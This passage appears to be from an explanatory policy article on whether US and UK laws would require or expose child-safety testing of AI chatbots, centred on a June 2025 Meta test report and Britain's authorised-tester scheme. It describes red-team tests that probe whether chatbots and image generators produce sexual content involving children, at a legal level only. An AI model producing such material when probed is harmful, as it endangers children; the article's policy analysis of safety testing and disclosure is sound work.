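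SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May and the Assembly on 31 August, then returned to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills on 10 September that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). SB 1119 was probably among them, although a companion bill, AB 2023, dealt with the same subject. The Assembly amended SB 1119 twice in August, so its final wording on testing and audits may differ from the June version.

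That month Newsom also signed two bills setting standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Such standards matter because a company usually pays its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Whether SB 1119 would have revealed the June 2025 report depends on the dispute between McCoy and Stone. The bill requires a company to assess a chatbot before making it available. If Meta never launched the product, it would not have had to do an assessment for California. If people in California were using it, as McCoy's word "deployed" may imply, the assessment should have included the failure rates, and an auditor could have found them there. Even then, the public document would have been the child safety policy, which describes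 a company's protective measures.

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. According to Hawley's office, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents of children who had died or harmed themselves in the room (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates consider its language too broad, according to The Record (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

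The bill regulates conduct, much like Biedscheid's order on chatbots in New Mexico. It would not have brought out the June 2025 report unless prosecutors had opened a case, so disclosure would still have depended on going to court. The bill could, however, make such a report a legal risk for the company that holds it. According to The Record, the sexual offence must be committed "knowingly", and a company's own table of failures would be very strong proof of knowledge. That would strengthen the worry that disclosure deters testing.

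Barring minors from companion chatbots could also reduce the need to test how the chatbots treat them, but only if companies can tell which users are minors.

Other proposals are competing with it. The House passed a children's online safety package on 29 June, but the Senate had different versions of some of the same measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

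Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a broader bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, said on 11 September 2025 that it had written to seven companies about children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) lists Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI. The seventh is Instagram, which the commission counted separately from its owner, Meta.

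The commission asked what steps, if any, the companies had taken to evaluate their chatbots' safety. That question covers internal tests, and it came only three months after the date on the June 2025 report. The inquiry was more likely than any other American measure to get the report to an official without a lawsuit. Meta may have handed it over, unless it read the questions as covering only chatbots available to the public.

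But in this inquiry the commission sent one set of questions to seven companies. It does not require any company to run tests or report future bad results. The commission can publish a study based on the answers, but it usually keeps companies' confidential documents private, so parents might read a general account of industry practice and never see the 66.8% figure.

### When a test can itself be a crime

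Any law that requires child-safety tests has to deal with a legal risk to testers that tests for hate speech or dangerous medical advice do not raise. It is illegal to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, and in Britain that includes images generated by AI, as the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. If a tester asks an image generator for such images and the safeguard fails, the tester may have committed a crime.

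According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI could produce such material, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Testers can partly avoid this problem by checking whether a model refuses a request without letting it complete an image. But that shows only how the model begins to respond, and does not test any filter that acts on finished images.

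The law is less of an obstacle to testing text, at least in the US. Federal law on child sexual abuse material covers images and video, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. It doesn't cover written role-play, though obscenity law may apply to some of the worst examples. McCoy spoke of "types of conversation", which suggests that much of the June 2025 testing involved text. Meta was evidently able to run its tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish child-safety results for text. The legal obstacle is therefore a weak excuse for releasing a text chatbot untested, though it is a much better explanation for gaps in the testing of products that also make pictures.

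British law covers more kinds of text. Possessing anything that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children is an offence there, and a chatbot's answer to a tester could qualify.

### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the government announced, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. The foundation, which finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed, had pressed for such a change. Its *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) records 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

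Parliament enacted the proposal in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The scheme works in stages:

1. Ministers make regulations that create a defence to certain offences, and Parliament must approve them.
2. The government authorises particular people or organisations to test technology, and can attach conditions or charge fees.
3. An authorised tester who produces prohibited material in the course of a test can rely on the defence.
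4. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations may make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

The listed offences include making and possessing indecent images of children and possessing written guidance on abuse, so the defence could protect people who test text chatbots as well as image generators. However, the sections in force only give ministers the power to create the defence through regulations. Ministers do not appear to have made those regulations as of early December 2026, and testers cannot rely on the defence until they do.

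The Act also does not require anyone to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. One called for a "mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision", according to Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a digest of the story. A government has to permit such tests before it requires them, since it cannot sensibly order a company to run a test that could send its staff to prison. But Reynolds's refusal to require independent tests of advanced models suggests that Britain will not make these tests mandatory soon.

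The British scheme would not have exposed the June 2025 report. Sections 111 and 112 do not entitle an outside tester to examine a company's unreleased model, or oblige a developer to share its test results. Ministers could partly change that by requiring any developer that wants the protection of authorisation to report serious failures to the government.

It is unclear whether American testers have any equivalent to the British scheme. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. That may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use to a team that deliberately runs hundreds of tests. Only Congress could provide a full equivalent, because a state can't excuse a federal crime.

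### A rule that would reach a cancelled product

If Meta's account is correct, none of these measures would reliably have made the June 2025 report public. The rules for released chatbots don't cover a product that a company withdraws before release, and the commission's inquiry could have obtained the report only if it had happened to come at the right time. To cover such cases, a law would have to require a company to report any child-safety test result above some threshold, whatever it then did with the product.

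Since 2017, American rules have required the sponsors of many clinical trials to submit their results to a public database even if the drug never reaches the market, because doctors and researchers can learn about the risks of similar drugs from one drug's bad results. Similar reasoning may apply to chatbots. Meta's products shared technology, so a fault in an unreleased one could have pointed to faults in those that teenagers were using.

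The comparison with clinical trials is limited because patients take risks to produce a trial's results, which gives the public a claim to those results, while contractors who send messages to an unreleased chatbot put nobody at risk. A duty triggered by bad results would also discourage testing unless the law required tests too. Those tests would have to be standardized enough to stop a company from choosing scenarios that its chatbot was sure to pass. Companies would also have to explain how they had tested, because publishing percentages alone would repeat the problem with the first Axios headline.

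A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the bad publicity and still be somewhat useful. An official who received Meta's results in June 2025 could have immediately asked whether the company had run the same tests on the AI characters that teenagers could already use, and what the failure rate was.
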